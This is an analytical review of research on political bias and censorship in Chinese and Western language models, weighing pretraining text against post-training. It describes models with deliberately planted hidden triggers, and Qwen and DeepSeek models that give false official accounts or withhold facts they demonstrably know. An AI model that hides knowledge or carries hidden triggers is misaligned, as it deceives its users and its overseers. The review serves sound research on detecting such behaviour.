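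The researchers then extended the test to more models, using GPT-4o to judge OpenAI's models and Claude 3 Opus to judge Anthropic's. On questions about China, the judges rated the answer to the Chinese prompt as more favourable to Beijing 68.8 percent of the time for Claude 3 Sonnet, 72.6 percent for GPT-3.5, 84.0 percent for GPT-4o and 88.2 percent for Claude 3 Opus. The tilt towards Beijing was therefore stronger in the larger model from each company. Correcting the results with human ratings made little difference.

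The pattern also appeared for Russia and North Korea, where the win rates ranged from 53.5 to 77.8 percent, but there was no clear pattern for Britain or the United States. This is some evidence that manners don't explain the whole gap. Chinese users might dislike blunt criticism of their own country, but it's less obvious why they would want a chatbot to be polite about Kim Jong Un. Chinese state media's friendlier coverage of the Russian and North Korean governments would be a simpler explanation.

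To check that the gap affects real users, the researchers collected 822 questions people had asked ChatGPT in Chinese and 130 from Chinese question-and-answer sites, all mentioning Xi Jinping or the Communist Party. The models again gave more favourable answers in Chinese. In a hand-coded sample of political conversations, about half the users wanted text for school essays or work and 30 percent wanted information or opinions, so a favourable slant could also end up in documents that other people read.

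A difference between a model's Chinese and English answers doesn't show which one is distorted. English-language coverage of China has its own slant, and the researchers acknowledge that ordinary Chinese text could be more positive than English text without any state involvement. The Llama experiment helps separate state influence from the effect of ordinary Chinese text, because scripted news shifted the answers more than general Chinese web pages did.

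### The follow-up on newer models

The paper spent almost a year and a half in review, and by then companies had retired most of the models in it, so the team repeated its analyses on newer models for the companion website. *Model Audit* reports the Chinese and English comparison for nine of them, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. A panel of six language models judged the answers to 828 questions about six countries. All nine models were more favourable to Chinese leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English.

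DeepSeek V4 Pro had a small gap between its Chinese and English answers, with a win rate of 59 percent on questions about China. Its English answers already favour China so strongly, for example by describing the legal system as "fundamentally fair and just", that its Chinese answers have little room to be more favourable. The small gap is therefore not evidence that state media influenced this model least.

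*Cross-Model Audit* avoids this problem by comparing different models' answers with each other. It uses a Bradley–Terry model, which works like a chess rating. Every combination of model and language gets a strength, and the probability that A's answer is judged more favourable than B's is:

P(A beats B) = a / (a + b)

*Model Audit* puts DeepSeek V4 Pro at about 40 times the odds of the average model, so it would win 40 of 41 comparisons with that model, or about 98 percent. This agrees with the Nature paper, in which DeepSeek-R1 was more pro-China than GPT-4o on 99 percent of the prompts.

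Chinese text can make an American model noticeably warmer towards Beijing, but DeepSeek's models go much further, in English as well as Chinese. Something at DeepSeek must account for the difference, and censorship training is an obvious candidate. But DeepSeek may also have used a larger share of Chinese text or filtered its English text, and the comparison can't separate these effects.

### Thirty-seven other countries

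If state media shape models through training text, they should do so outside China too. Waight and colleagues looked for this effect in 37 other countries, each home to at least 70 percent of its national language's speakers. Examples are Vietnam, Turkmenistan, Poland and Norway. The researchers gave four models 4,941 prompts, in English and in the local language, and compared the results with each country's score on the World Press Freedom Index.

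The less free a country's press, the more answers in its language favoured its government compared with answers in English. In the countries with the freest press, local-language answers were about as favourable as English ones or slightly less so. The pattern appeared only for questions about the country itself. It mostly held when the researchers used Spanish or Chinese instead of English as the comparison language, except for Claude Sonnet with Chinese. GPT-5.5 showed the same pattern in the follow-up.

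This is a correlation across countries, and countries with little press freedom differ from the rest in other ways too. Some of their languages have little text online, and a model that writes poor Turkmen may give blander answers in it. That can't be the whole explanation, since Estonian is also a small language and its speakers have one of the freest presses in the world.

The dataset from Li and colleagues allows a more direct test, which would replace the press freedom score with the amount of state-controlled text in each language. State media supply 8.3 percent of web pages in Turkmen and 7.7 percent in Norwegian Nynorsk, but all the Nynorsk state media pages come from independent public broadcasters. If state control is what shapes answers, a model should favour the government in Turkmen but not in Nynorsk. Uyghur has the highest share of state media pages of any language, 17.8 percent,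 and 58.5 percent of those pages come from controlled outlets. A model's Uyghur answers about Xinjiang could therefore depend heavily on a few official sources, though these figures cover every country's outlets, not only China's.

Waight and colleagues also ran a smaller study of public health advice, using vaccine schedules from more than 59 countries. Its results suggest that other institutions can influence models in the same way when they publish a lot of consistent text in a language that few other sources use, so the mechanism doesn't seem to depend on authoritarian content or on anyone meaning to influence AI. In an article for Good Authority, the team says it has no evidence that governments were trying to influence models.

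### Political leanings in English corpora

Research on English models has produced similar evidence. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, studied OLMo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia, whose training text is public. They classified samples of the text as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in every dataset, by ratios from 1.7:1 to 6.3:1. About 5.4 percent of the pretraining documents were politically engaged, compared with 2.5 percent of the post-training ones.

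The researchers measured the models' own positions with 239 statements from European voting-advice websites, such as one on whether childcare should be free. They asked the models about each statement in 72 wordings, 30 times each. Across eight policy areas, the models' positions correlated strongly with those in the training text (r = 0.88). The correlation was already present in most base checkpoints and remained after post-training.

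This supports the idea that a model picks up political attitudes in pretraining, even if no developer intends it. The evidence is limited because it covers only eight policy areas. If those are the data points, the 95 percent confidence interval for the correlation runs from about 0.5 to 0.98. The corpora also held very similar positions, so the researchers couldn't see what happens when the politics of a corpus changes. The Llama experiment did change the corpus, which makes it better evidence of cause and effect.

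### Keeping the language and changing the politics

None of the three sets of text in the Llama experiment came from a free Chinese-language press. The general web pages excluded most state-coordinated text, but censors had been deleting criticism from the mainland web for years. The experiment can therefore show what official text adds, but not what the deleted text would have contributed.

The missing comparison is between Chinese texts with different politics. Researchers could train one copy of Llama 2 on articles from Taiwanese newspapers and another on mainland articles about the same subjects. If both copies became equally favourable to Beijing, the cause would be something about the Chinese language or Llama's weak grasp of it. If only the mainland copy did, the cause would be the politics of the text. Assistants that developers in Taiwan or Singapore have built on an American base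 model could serve the same purpose if those developers published what they added.

For *Analysis of LLM Bias (Chinese Propaganda & Anti-US Sentiment) in DeepSeek-R1*, Huang, Lin and colleagues (2025) wrote 1,200 questions based on Chinese-language news. They put each question to DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini-high in simplified Chinese, traditional Chinese and English, collecting 7,200 answers. Mainland China uses simplified characters, while Taiwan and Hong Kong use traditional ones, so the script roughly indicates which society a text comes from. If a model's answers reflected its training text in each script, they should be less aligned with the Chinese government's positions in traditional Chinese than in simplified.

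Script is an imperfect stand-in for politics, because training in one script can affect answers in the other. In the Llama experiment, training on simplified Chinese news also shifted the answers in traditional Chinese. Someone in Taipei who asks an American model a question in traditional characters may therefore get an answer influenced by the People's Daily. R1 and o3-mini-high also come from different companies, so a gap between them in the same script could have causes other than politics.

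### Favourable tone is not refusal

Osmonbekov (2026) wrote in Fortune that American models may not be entirely immune to Beijing's censorship. "Censorship" here covers both giving answers that favour the state and refusing to answer. The six studies measured only the first, and they show that Chinese text makes answers more favourable to the state.

The researchers mostly removed refusals before calculating their results. In the memorization test, they dropped phrases that a model declined to complete, on average 63 state phrases and 40 ordinary ones per model. That small difference might reflect general caution about political text, and it is the closest the paper comes to evidence on refusal. They also removed 37 refusals from the test with real users' questions. They scored the Llama models only on how favourable their answers were.

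How researchers treat refusals can also change the measured tone. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model answers 80 of 100 questions in both languages, and its Chinese answer is more favourable on 56 of those. It refuses the other 20 only in Chinese. If researchers leave out the refusals, the Chinese win rate is 56/80, or 70 percent. If they count each refusal as a loss to the English answer, the rate drops to 56 percent, which would make the model look more neutral.

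This is a practical problem for the newer models. *Model Audit* notes that the original method kept refusals, which typically lost, so the follow-up excludes every question that a model refused in either language. That removed 22.5 percent of the questions for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 23.8 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Only 144 of the 828 questions are about China, so DeepSeek must have refused at least about 40 questions about other countries. The models often cited a policy of non-interference when asked about foreign leaders. In *Cross-National Audit*, the follow-up to the study of 37 countries, DeepSeek V4 Pro refused 33.6 percent of the questions and GPT-5.5 refused 2.5 percent.

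Google's Gemini refused about as often as DeepSeek's model on a set of questions about leaders and governments, so not every refusal should be read as Chinese censorship. The two companies may have had different reasons for the refusals, and the totals don't show whether the models refused the same questions.

GPT-4o is the clearest example of a change in tone without refusals. It had memorized phrases from state media, and its answers about China were more favourable in Chinese 84 percent of the time, yet it refused none of Pan and Xu's 145 sensitive questions in Chinese. Training on state media evidently didn't make it refuse. This doesn't prove that training text can never cause refusals, because OpenAI's post-training might have suppressed such a tendency, and a model trained mostly on Chinese text might behave differently.

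Researchers therefore need to judge the causes of refusals separately from the causes of answers that give the official account. When a Chinese model refuses a question that American models answer, there is almost no direct evidence that Chinese training text is responsible, so post-training or a filter is the better guess. When the model gives the official account, Chinese text alone could have produced at least part of that answer, as it did in Llama 2. Over four generations, Alibaba's Qwen models have moved from refusing towards giving the official account. The more Chinese models reframe instead of refusing, the harder it is to tell from their answers alone whether anyone trained them to do so.

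## Comparing a model before and after post-training

Some developers publish the base checkpoint of an open-weight model along with the chat checkpoint. A researcher who has both doesn't have to rely on the finished model's answers alone and can measure what changed in between:

change in post-training = behaviour of the chat checkpoint − behaviour of the base checkpoint

The base and chat checkpoints learned from the same corpus, so a post that censors deleted is missing from both. If the base checkpoint writes that soldiers killed protesters in Beijing in 1989 and the chat checkpoint writes that they held a parade, a gap in the corpus can't explain the difference. The checkpoints are also the same size and had the same pretraining budget, which rules out most differences in developer skill.

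A change between the base and chat checkpoints can't be caused by pretraining text alone, but that text may still contribute. If it included coverage of the protests from both the People's Daily and a Hong Kong newspaper, post-training that rewards formal, respectful prose could make the chat checkpoint sound more like the People's Daily, even if no post-training example mentioned politics.

The before-and-after comparison also measures too much, because the base checkpoint lacks all of post-training, while the imagined twin lacks only the political examples. In the earlier invented example, censorship training accounted for 50 − 12 = 38 points. If the base checkpoint refused only 3 of the 100 questions, the difference would be 47 points, and 9 of those would come from ordinary safety training. Researchers therefore also need a Western base and chat pair.

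### Questioning a text predictor

A base checkpoint only continues text, so it may follow "What happened in Tiananmen Square in 1989?" with a forum reply that blames the students. *On the Methodological Pitfalls of Evaluating Base LLMs for Reasoning* (Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas, 2025) argues that standards like correctness don't match what pretraining teaches a model to do. The paper is about reasoning tests, but political tests have the same problem. A base checkpoint may produce a propaganda line only because the prompt looked like part of a propaganda page.

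Researchers can give the model the opening of a document that would contain the answer, such as "In June 1989, soldiers in Beijing", and read how it continues. They can also write the prompt as a labelled question with a space for the answer, a format common on the web. Or they can supply finished sentences and compare the probabilities the model assigns them. This last method works the same way on both checkpoints and doesn't need a judge to grade answers, but it measures relative probability, not the text a user would see.

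Prompt format can greatly change how often a model refuses. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) tested chat models on harmful requests with and without the markers that normally follow a user's message. Removing the markers cut refusals from 96.0 to 58.9 percent for Llama 3 8B and from 100 to 85.3 percent for Llama 2 7B, with the same weights. A researcher who questions the chat checkpoint in its usual format and the base checkpoint in plain text would mix the effect of the format with that of post-training.

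Refusal counts can also miss a change entirely, because newer Chinese models often reframe instead of refusing. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* reports that one model family's refusals of politically sensitive prompts fell from 25 percent to zero over three generations. Comparing refusal counts could therefore show no difference between that family's newest chat checkpoint and its base.

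### Base checkpoints that have read chatbots' answers

Base models don't refuse consistently, but many now refuse quite often. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) describes base models as not refusing harmful requests, though it found that they already had the internal signal that chat training later connects to refusal. *Base LLMs refuse too*, a post from the same year, found that base models refused 48 percent of harmful requests and chat models refused 90 percent. Both refused 3 percent of harmless ones.

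The gap is even smaller for some newer models. *Do LLMs Know Their Vulnerable Scenarios?* (July 2026) reported that when three base checkpoints were given 200 harmful requests directly, Qwen refused 97.5 percent, LLaMA 47.5 percent and Ministral 29.5 percent. Post-training could therefore raise Qwen's refusals by at most 2.5 points, compared with up to 52.5 for LLaMA. Subtracting Qwen's base refusal rate from its post-trained rate would suggest that Alibaba's post-training added almost no caution, because the model was already cautious before that stage.

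A likely reason is that pretraining text now contains a lot of chatbot output. Since ChatGPT's release in November 2022, people have posted its answers and apologies across the web. Developers also add similar text on purpose. Alibaba added instruction examples and text written by earlier Qwen models to Qwen2's pretraining data, and used those models to filter the corpus. In a Hugging Face discussion, *Are Qwen models pretrained or continuously pretrained?*, a user complained that Qwen's base models respond to a single word or simple phrase by producing instructions.

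*Base LLMs refuse too* offers some support for this explanation. In Gemma 2 and Qwen 1.5, chat training reinforced a refusal mechanism that the base model already had. The pattern was different in the first LLaMA, whose training data predates ChatGPT.

The same thing could happen with politics if a Chinese chat model writes part of the next generation's corpus, because the next base checkpoint may learn its evasions as ordinary text. Censorship training in one generation would then look like a corpus effect in the next, and comparing the newer base and chat checkpoints would miss it. Filtering can also limit what a base checkpoint learns, as *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2026) showed by removing dangerous material before pretraining. China's national standard requires developers to filter their training data, so a Chinese base checkpoint may already carry political influence.

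### Seven pairs and a forced choice

Bladon and Brinnae Bent, of Duke University, compared the base and chat checkpoints of seven small open-weight models, four Chinese and three Western, on invented disputes between two countries. In one dispute, one country's military aircraft enters the other's airspace, and the other country shoots it down. The model has to choose whether country A or country B acted more justifiably.

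The researchers didn't ask the models to write an answer. They read the probabilities that each model gave to "A" and "B" as the next piece of text:

score = log P(A) − log P(B)

They averaged the scores over both orders of the countries, so a bias toward answering "A" would cancel out. On their scale, 0 means no preference, +1 means odds of about 2.7 to 1 in China's favour, and +3 means about 20 to 1. They also asked which country acted less justifiably, and kept only the 31 of 79 scenarios where the preferred answer usually flipped. The scores are for English prompts, and the published changes were calculated from unrounded figures.

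| Model pair | Base | Chat | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B (Alibaba) | −0.15 | +2.91 | +3.06 |
| GLM 4 9B (Zhipu) | −1.47 | −0.10 | +1.36 |
| Baichuan 2 7B (Baichuan) | −0.25 | +0.17 | +0.42 |
| Yi 1.5 9B (01.AI) | −0.47 | −0.72 | −0.25 |
| Mistral 7B, Llama 3 8B and Gemma 4 8B | −0.2 to −0.7 | −1.0 to −2.8 | −0.7 to −2.0 |

Qwen's large change can't come only from its corpus, since its base checkpoint was almost neutral. The results for the other Chinese models are much weaker. Baichuan's chat model isn't clearly different from neutral, and Yi moved away from China.

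In six of the seven pairs, post-training moved the model in the direction expected from its developer's country. That could easily happen by chance (p = 0.125). A second test that accounts for the size of each change gives p = 0.032. But Bladon and Bent suspect that GLM's "base" checkpoint had already been trained on instruction data, and they exclude it from their claim that base models are nearly neutral. Without GLM, the second test gives p of about 0.07 (calculated from the published changes), so the pattern across developers is suggestive at best.

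Post-training moved the Chinese models an average of about 1.1 points towards China and the Western models about 1.2 points away from it, so roughly half the gap that opened between the two groups came from Western post-training. Mistral accounts for much of the Western average, but its result is unreliable because its base checkpoint gave almost no probability to either "A" or "B". Llama and Gemma each moved by about 0.7 or 0.8 points. Qwen moved about four times as far, which is hard to explain as a normal side effect of turning a text predictor into an assistant.

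#### What the scores leave out

Bladon and Bent left out Taiwan, Tiananmen, Xinjiang, Hong Kong and the origins of COVID, the subjects where they expected Chinese preferences to be strongest, so their study doesn't test censorship. They found a much broader preference for China in Qwen. Its average score was almost the same on politically charged disputes (+3.10) as on procedural ones (+3.09), and it even favoured an invented country with a Chinese-sounding name, Zhaodong, over one called Bretherland. Training examples about a list of forbidden subjects probably wouldn't produce this by themselves, although examples that defend China's image in general might.

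The size of the preference also depends on how the researchers asked. When the chat models could write a sentence or two of reasoning before choosing, Qwen's score fell from +2.91 to +0.84, and its final choices split almost evenly between China and the other country. A user asking about a border dispute might therefore notice much less bias than the +2.91 score suggests.

Bladon and Bent acknowledge another possibility, that the base models had preferences the multiple-choice questions didn't reveal. This seems less likely for Qwen, because its base checkpoint put over 99 percent of its probability on "A" or "B" and was still neutral, but they can't rule it out. All four Chinese pairs date from 2023 or 2024, and none has more than 9 billion parameters. DeepSeek has published V3's base checkpoint, so testing a much larger pair is possible, though expensive.

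### A Qwen base checkpoint on forbidden subjects

Sanchez (2026), in *Correcting Suppressed Log-Probabilities in Language Models with Post-Transformer Adapters*, did test forbidden subjects, on the base checkpoint of Alibaba's Qwen3-8B. He wrote 31 true statements on subjects such as Tibet, Xinjiang and Taiwan, each with false alternatives that resemble the official account. The model passes if it rates the true sentence as the most probable:

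margin = log P(true sentence) − log P(most probable false sentence)

The model passed 14 of the 31 tests. On neutral facts, such as that the government sent troops against protesters in 1989, it passed 8 of 9. On three sets of harsher statements, ordered from least to most provocative, it passed 2 of 9, 3 of 8 and 1 of 5. Sanchez takes this as a sign that the model has the knowledge but suppresses it when the framing is more intense.

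I don't think the results show suppression. The harsher statements describe different facts from the neutral ones. The neutral Tiananmen statement is about troops, while the most provocative one is about censors removing references to the massacre, so the model may know less about the second. Where Sanchez prints an example with its alternatives, the true sentence is ranked against three false ones, so a random ranking would put it first a quarter of the time. The model passed 6 of the 22 harsher statements, or 27 percent, which looks more like having no preference than suppression.

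The margin also sums the probabilities of every word, which penalizes longer sentences. Another table in the same paper gives the unmodified model a pass rate of only 6.5 percent on random subsets of the 31 facts, which is hard to reconcile with 14 out of 31. Sanchez also didn't test a Western base model on the statements. If Llama's base model failed most of the harsher ones too, the cause would be how he wrote them, not anything specific to Qwen.

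A Qwen chat model that gets the harsher facts wrong may not have learned this in post-training, because its base checkpoint didn't favour the truth on them either. A proper test would give the same statements to the base and chat checkpoints of both Qwen and Llama. So far, Bladon and Bent have compared base and chat checkpoints, but not on the forbidden subjects, which Sanchez tested without making that comparison.

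### Comparing activations instead of answers

Haselhorst and colleagues avoid the problem of questioning a base checkpoint by not asking either model to write anything. They compare activations, the lists of numbers that a model computes at each of its layers while it reads a prompt. Their method, activation-matched fine-tuning, has four steps:

1. Run the chat checkpoint on several thousand ordinary prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, and record its activations.
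2. Fine-tune a copy of the base checkpoint until its activations on those prompts resemble the recorded ones. This copy becomes the reference model.
3. Run a separate set of prompts through the reference and the chat checkpoint.
4. Measure how much their activations still differ on each prompt.

The fine-tuning in step 2 minimizes the average squared distance between the two models' activations:

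(1/N) × Σₓ Σₗ ‖rₗ(x) − cₗ(x)‖²

Here N is the number of training prompts, and rₗ(x) and cₗ(x) are the reference and chat checkpoints' activations at layer l on prompt x. In practice, Haselhorst and colleagues also scale each layer so that the deepest ones don't dominate.

The reference learns what post-training changed on ordinary prompts, such as following instructions and sounding polite. If those prompts include few or no questions about Tiananmen, the reference is unlikely to learn changes that post-training made only for that subject. A large remaining difference on a Tiananmen question therefore points to a change specific to that subject. The method fails if the behaviour is common in the reference's training prompts, because the reference would learn it too.

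Haselhorst and colleagues measure the remaining difference in two ways. The Euclidean score adds up the distances between the activations, and the cosine score compares only their directions:

Euclidean: s(x) = Σₗ ‖rₗ(x) − cₗ(x)‖

Cosine: s(x) = Σₗ (1 − cos(rₗ(x), cₗ(x)))

They then compare each group of prompts with harmless ones:

z = (group's mean score − mean score of harmless prompts) / standard deviation for harmless prompts

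Claude Opus 4.7 wrote 518 groups of ten test prompts, covering everyday queries and a few subjects the researchers picked in advance. One group was about politically sensitive topics in China. A group with a z-score of 0 looks ordinary, and one above 1.645 is in roughly the top 5 percent.

#### Chinese models, planted behaviours and Llama 2

The researchers also tested models with deliberately planted behaviours to see what a hidden behaviour looks like under this method. One model quotes Voldemort when a user expresses an obsession with Harry Potter. Another favours redistribution only when a user claims to have a federal job and asks for a policy position.

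| Model and behaviour | Cosine z | Euclidean z |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 with planted Harry Potter trigger | +204.26 | +40.44 |
| Qwen2.5 with planted policy slant | +6.98 | +4.81 |
| Qwen2.5, China-sensitive topics | +5.01 | +4.33 |
| DeepSeek 7B, China-sensitive topics | +0.85 | +1.76 |
| Llama 2, China-sensitive topics | Below average, no figure given | Below average, no figure given |

The China group ranked first of all 518 groups for Qwen. Held-out prompts on neighbouring subjects scored slightly below average (−0.25 on the cosine score), so the difference seems specific to the sensitive questions. Haselhorst and colleagues call the Chinese signal substantially weaker than any planted one. This holds for most of the planted behaviours, but Qwen's Euclidean score is only slightly lower than that of the planted policy slant.

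Qwen's exact score is uncertain. An appendix gives +3.60 (cosine) and +4.40 (Euclidean) for what seems to be the same group, possibly from a different sample of prompts. Most of the results also come from a single run. The difference is small in absolute terms. The average cosine distance for all groups in the appendix is 0.00476, with a standard deviation of 0.00106, so a z-score of +3.60 is a distance of about 0.0086, less than twice the average.

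The DeepSeek result is very weak. If the groups follow a bell curve, as they roughly did, about 100 of the 518 would score at least +0.85 by chance. The Euclidean score is just over the 5 percent threshold, which about 26 groups would pass by chance. This doesn't conflict with Naseh and colleagues' evidence of censorship in R1, because the model tested here is much older and smaller. The test prompts were all in English, so they could miss political training done mostly in Chinese.

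The Llama 2 control tests whether any chat model might differ from its base on questions about Chinese politics. Haselhorst and colleagues ran the same procedure on Llama 2's base and chat checkpoints, and the China group scored below the harmless average, which suggests the spike isn't a normal result of post-training. But one Western model is a small control group, and because of the missing figure, the two results can't be properly compared. Meta also had little reason to train Llama 2 specially on Chinese politics. A fairer comparison would test whether an American model spikes on American controversies, since companies everywhere may take extra care with subjects their own users and governments argue about.

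The ranking within Qwen is some evidence against general caution, because the 518 groups include requests for weapons and hate speech, yet the China group scored higher than all of them. But the ranking could have other explanations. The reference could have learned ordinary refusals from WildChat, whose real conversations presumably include some harmful requests. And if Qwen's base checkpoint already refuses harmful requests, post-training had little left to change there, and the ranking might mean only that the political change came later than the general caution.

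The reference may not always have started from the right checkpoint. For the Qwen result, Haselhorst and colleagues write that the base model learned to match the chat model's activations, but their limitations section describes the starting model in the censorship tests as a relative from the same family rather than a direct ancestor. If so, some of the difference could come from pretraining, which this design is supposed to exclude. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) found an internal feature linked to alignment with the Chinese government in both DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3, but its design has the same problem because it didn't hold the corpus fixed.

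### From a change to an intention

A change that is clearly political and clearly the result of post-training might still not be deliberate. Bladon and Bent point out that training for other goals, such as helpfulness or fewer refusals, could shift a model's attitudes to countries as a side effect. Haselhorst and colleagues write in their appendix that they are highly confident Alibaba trained the behaviour in deliberately, but their evidence supports only what they write elsewhere, that comparing base and instruction-tuned models can't establish intent.

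A company could add political limits to a model by accident through distillation, in which a developer trains one model on another's answers. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) cites Naseh and colleagues as finding that R1's censorship passes to models distilled from it. A startup that distilled R1 for its mathematical skill might also pick up its censorship of Tiananmen. Post-training would then have created an unintended difference on Chinese politics between the startup's base and chat checkpoints.

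Comparing one Alibaba base model with its chat version isn't enough to establish how the company's post-training affects its other models. Naseh and colleagues gave QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba, the 10,030 prompts that R1 had censored and counted only 13 clear refusals. That count excludes answers that follow the official line, so QwQ may be less open than it looks.

Comparing the same base checkpoint after post-training by different companies would come closer to isolating the effect of censorship training. There is some informal evidence of this kind. For *An Analysis of Chinese LLM Censorship and Bias with Qwen 2 Instruct*, Leonard Lin collected about 95 questions that Alibaba's chat model refused. The software developer Simon Willison summarized Lin's tests on his blog, reporting that third-party versions of Qwen 2 called Dolphin showed little or none of this censorship (Willison,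 2024). This suggests that the refusals came from Alibaba's post-training rather than its pretraining corpus. But Dolphin's makers try to reduce refusals of every kind, so the comparison can't separate political training from general caution.

Checkpoints from partway through post-training would show when a change appeared. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) already compares how the base, supervised fine-tuned and final chat versions of Llama 3.1 8B handle harmful requests. Bladon and Bent suggest doing the same for national preferences with OLMo, whose developer publishes intermediate checkpoints. If a Chinese developer released similar checkpoints, researchers could see whether the official account appears during training on written examples or on people's preferences. Written examples would be easier to trace to a company's instructions, because preferences could also reflect what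 annotators found polite.

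## Whether the model lacks a fact or withholds it

Few developers publish checkpoints from partway through post-training, but anyone can question a finished model until it becomes clear whether it knows more than it normally says. Researchers use such tests to argue that gaps in the training text aren't the reason for a model's silence. The argument has four steps:

1. If censorship left a gap in the corpus, the model doesn't know the missing fact.
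2. Under some conditions, the model states the fact.
3. So the model does know it, and ignorance isn't the reason it usually says nothing or says something false.
4. So somebody trained the model to withhold the fact.

The first three steps are sound if the researchers check carefully that the model knows the fact. The fourth is a much stronger claim, and the tests so far don't establish it.

### What counts as knowing a fact

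Censorship seldom removes a fact from a corpus completely. Chinese developers also train on English text, so a model can learn that Liu Xiaobo won the Nobel Peace Prize even if censors have deleted every Chinese page that says so. In *Refusal Steering*, García-Ferrero, Montero and Orus (2025) worked with Qwen models that refused most questions about sensitive Chinese subjects, and found that the models still held a good deal of knowledge about those subjects, including several points of view. They suspect that completely removing a subject from today's large corpora is extremely hard.

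One correct answer doesn't prove that a model knows a fact, though. If a researcher asks whether soldiers fired on the protesters in 1989, a model that lacks the fact can still guess correctly half the time. The wording of a question can also give the answer away. A good test therefore uses open questions that supply none of the facts, and repeats each one many times.

A slanted corpus would also produce occasional true answers, even without censorship training. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a corpus has 90 pages with the official account of an event and 10 with an accurate one. A model that imitates this corpus will give the accurate account about one time in ten. In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) point to occasional correct answers as a sign that Chinese models have knowledge they are trained to suppress.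 Such answers are good evidence that the models have the knowledge, but not that they were trained to suppress it. Their main experiment is more informative because it measures how often the models answer truthfully when only the circumstances of the question change.

### Ninety questions that Qwen answered falsely

Casademunt and colleagues had GPT-5.2 write 960 questions on 12 subjects, such as Falun Gong, the Great Leap Forward and Xinjiang. They asked Alibaba's Qwen3-32B each question five times, and GPT-4.1 scored the answers from 0 (false) to 100 (correct), with 50 for a refusal. They kept the 100 questions with the lowest scores, with a limit per subject, and used 10 to tune their methods and 90 to test them. Because a refusal scored higher than a falsehood, the test mostly covers questions that Qwen answers wrongly rather than ones it always declines. The test is therefore useful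 for studying inaccurate answers like those in Pan and Xu's study, which ignorance could easily explain.

To get the reference facts, the researchers collected 20 answers per question from GPT-4.1-mini, an American model that answers these questions freely. They split the answers into single facts, kept those that appeared in at least three answers, and had Google's Gemini 3 Flash verify them. This left more than 1,500 facts. For a question about the symbols people in China use to remember Tiananmen, the facts include candles and the image of Tank Man.

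The researchers then tried several ways to get more truthful answers from the models. They changed how they presented the question, put truthful answers on unrelated subjects before it, or fine-tuned the model on general examples of honesty. None of these methods supplies facts about the censored subjects. The table shows the results when the conversation already contained the model's own correct answers to unrelated questions. The "honesty score" is Gemini's rating, from 0 to 100, of how accurate and complete an answer is.

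| Model | Honesty score | Reference facts stated per answer | Answers that contradict a reference fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 15.3 → 76.9 | 14.8% → 74.4% | 37.6% → 13.1% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 26.9 → 74.6 | 24.5% → 61.8% | 43.9% → 17.7% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 27.1 → 50.5 | 25.4% → 45.2% | 43.8% → 31.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 42.8 → 66.1 | 44.9% → 72.3% | 36.6% → 20.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini, asked normally | 94.0 | 82.0% | 3.9% |

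Changing the form of the question worked better for two of the models, raising the honesty score to 82.6 for DeepSeek and 75.6 for Qwen3.5. No technique removed every false answer.

Ignorance can explain few of DeepSeek's omissions. Asked each question ten times normally, DeepSeek never addressed 49.1 percent of the reference facts. With the unrelated answers in the conversation, that share fell to 4.4 percent. DeepSeek stated 92 percent of the facts correctly more often than it contradicted them, so gaps in its training data could explain its failure on at most about 8 percent.

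This measure is generous, because a fact counts as stated even if only one of ten answers mentions it. The answers also got much longer when the researchers changed the form of the question, which gave them more chances to include a fact. The extra length also left more room for mistakes, yet the share of answers that contradicted a reference fact fell in every row of the table.

The evidence that the model withholds facts is weaker for the smallest model, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking. Fine-tuning it on general honesty examples unrelated to China raised the share of facts it stated across ten answers from 26 to 73 percent. But its average honesty score reached only about 40, and it still contradicted a fifth of the facts. Casademunt and colleagues say that either stronger censorship or lower general ability could explain its low scores. A model this small may not know many of the details.

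The reference facts are those on which two American models agree. That is unlikely to matter for whether the army killed protesters, but on a subject like the origins of COVID, a model could lose points for disagreeing with an uncertain view. The questions are also in English, so the results show what the models know when asked in English but little about what they learned from Chinese pages.

#### Why the form of the question matters

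Casademunt and colleagues found that answers became noticeably more honest even when the earlier conversation consisted of random chat instead of truthful answers. They suggest that censorship training may weaken in long conversations because it mostly covered single questions. This would point to post-training, since unrelated chat probably wouldn't supply facts missing from the training data.

A slanted corpus could still produce part of the effect. A model that imitates its corpus writes differently depending on the kind of document it seems to be continuing. After a series of factual questions and answers, the most likely continuation resembles a reference book, and English reference books don't usually follow the Communist Party's account. One of the techniques also indicates to the model which kind of account the researchers want. To separate the effect of the corpus from that of censorship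 training, they would need to apply the same techniques to a model trained on similar text without political post-training.

### Models that recognise their own false answers

If a model doesn't know what happened, it shouldn't be able to tell that its answer is false. Casademunt and colleagues tested this by showing each of the two smaller Qwen models its own answers, as if another model had written them, and asking whether they were accurate. They scored the judgements by balanced accuracy:

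balanced accuracy = (share of false answers flagged + share of true answers not flagged) / 2

Qwen3-32B flagged 80.9 percent of its false answers and left 91.7 percent of its true ones unflagged, so its balanced accuracy, the average of the two, was 86.3 percent. Guessing would give 50 percent, and GPT-4.1-mini scored 91.8 percent on the same answers. The 8-billion-parameter model scored 83.2 percent, compared with 96.3 percent for GPT-4.1-mini.

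The result depended heavily on how the researchers asked. When they asked the smaller model directly whether it had just said anything inaccurate, it flagged 20.5 percent of its false answers and 51.6 percent of its true ones, which is worse than guessing. When the answers were presented as someone else's, the same model flagged 95.5 percent of the false ones. Ignorance can't explain this difference, because the answers and the model's weights were the same in both tests.

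The researchers also trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's activations, on examples unrelated to China. In each pair of examples, the model gave the same answer word for word, once after an instruction to be accurate and once after an instruction to be inaccurate. On the censored answers, the probes reached 71.3 percent for Qwen3-32B and 82.7 percent for the smaller model. This suggests the models represent some difference between true and false statements, even on the censored subjects.

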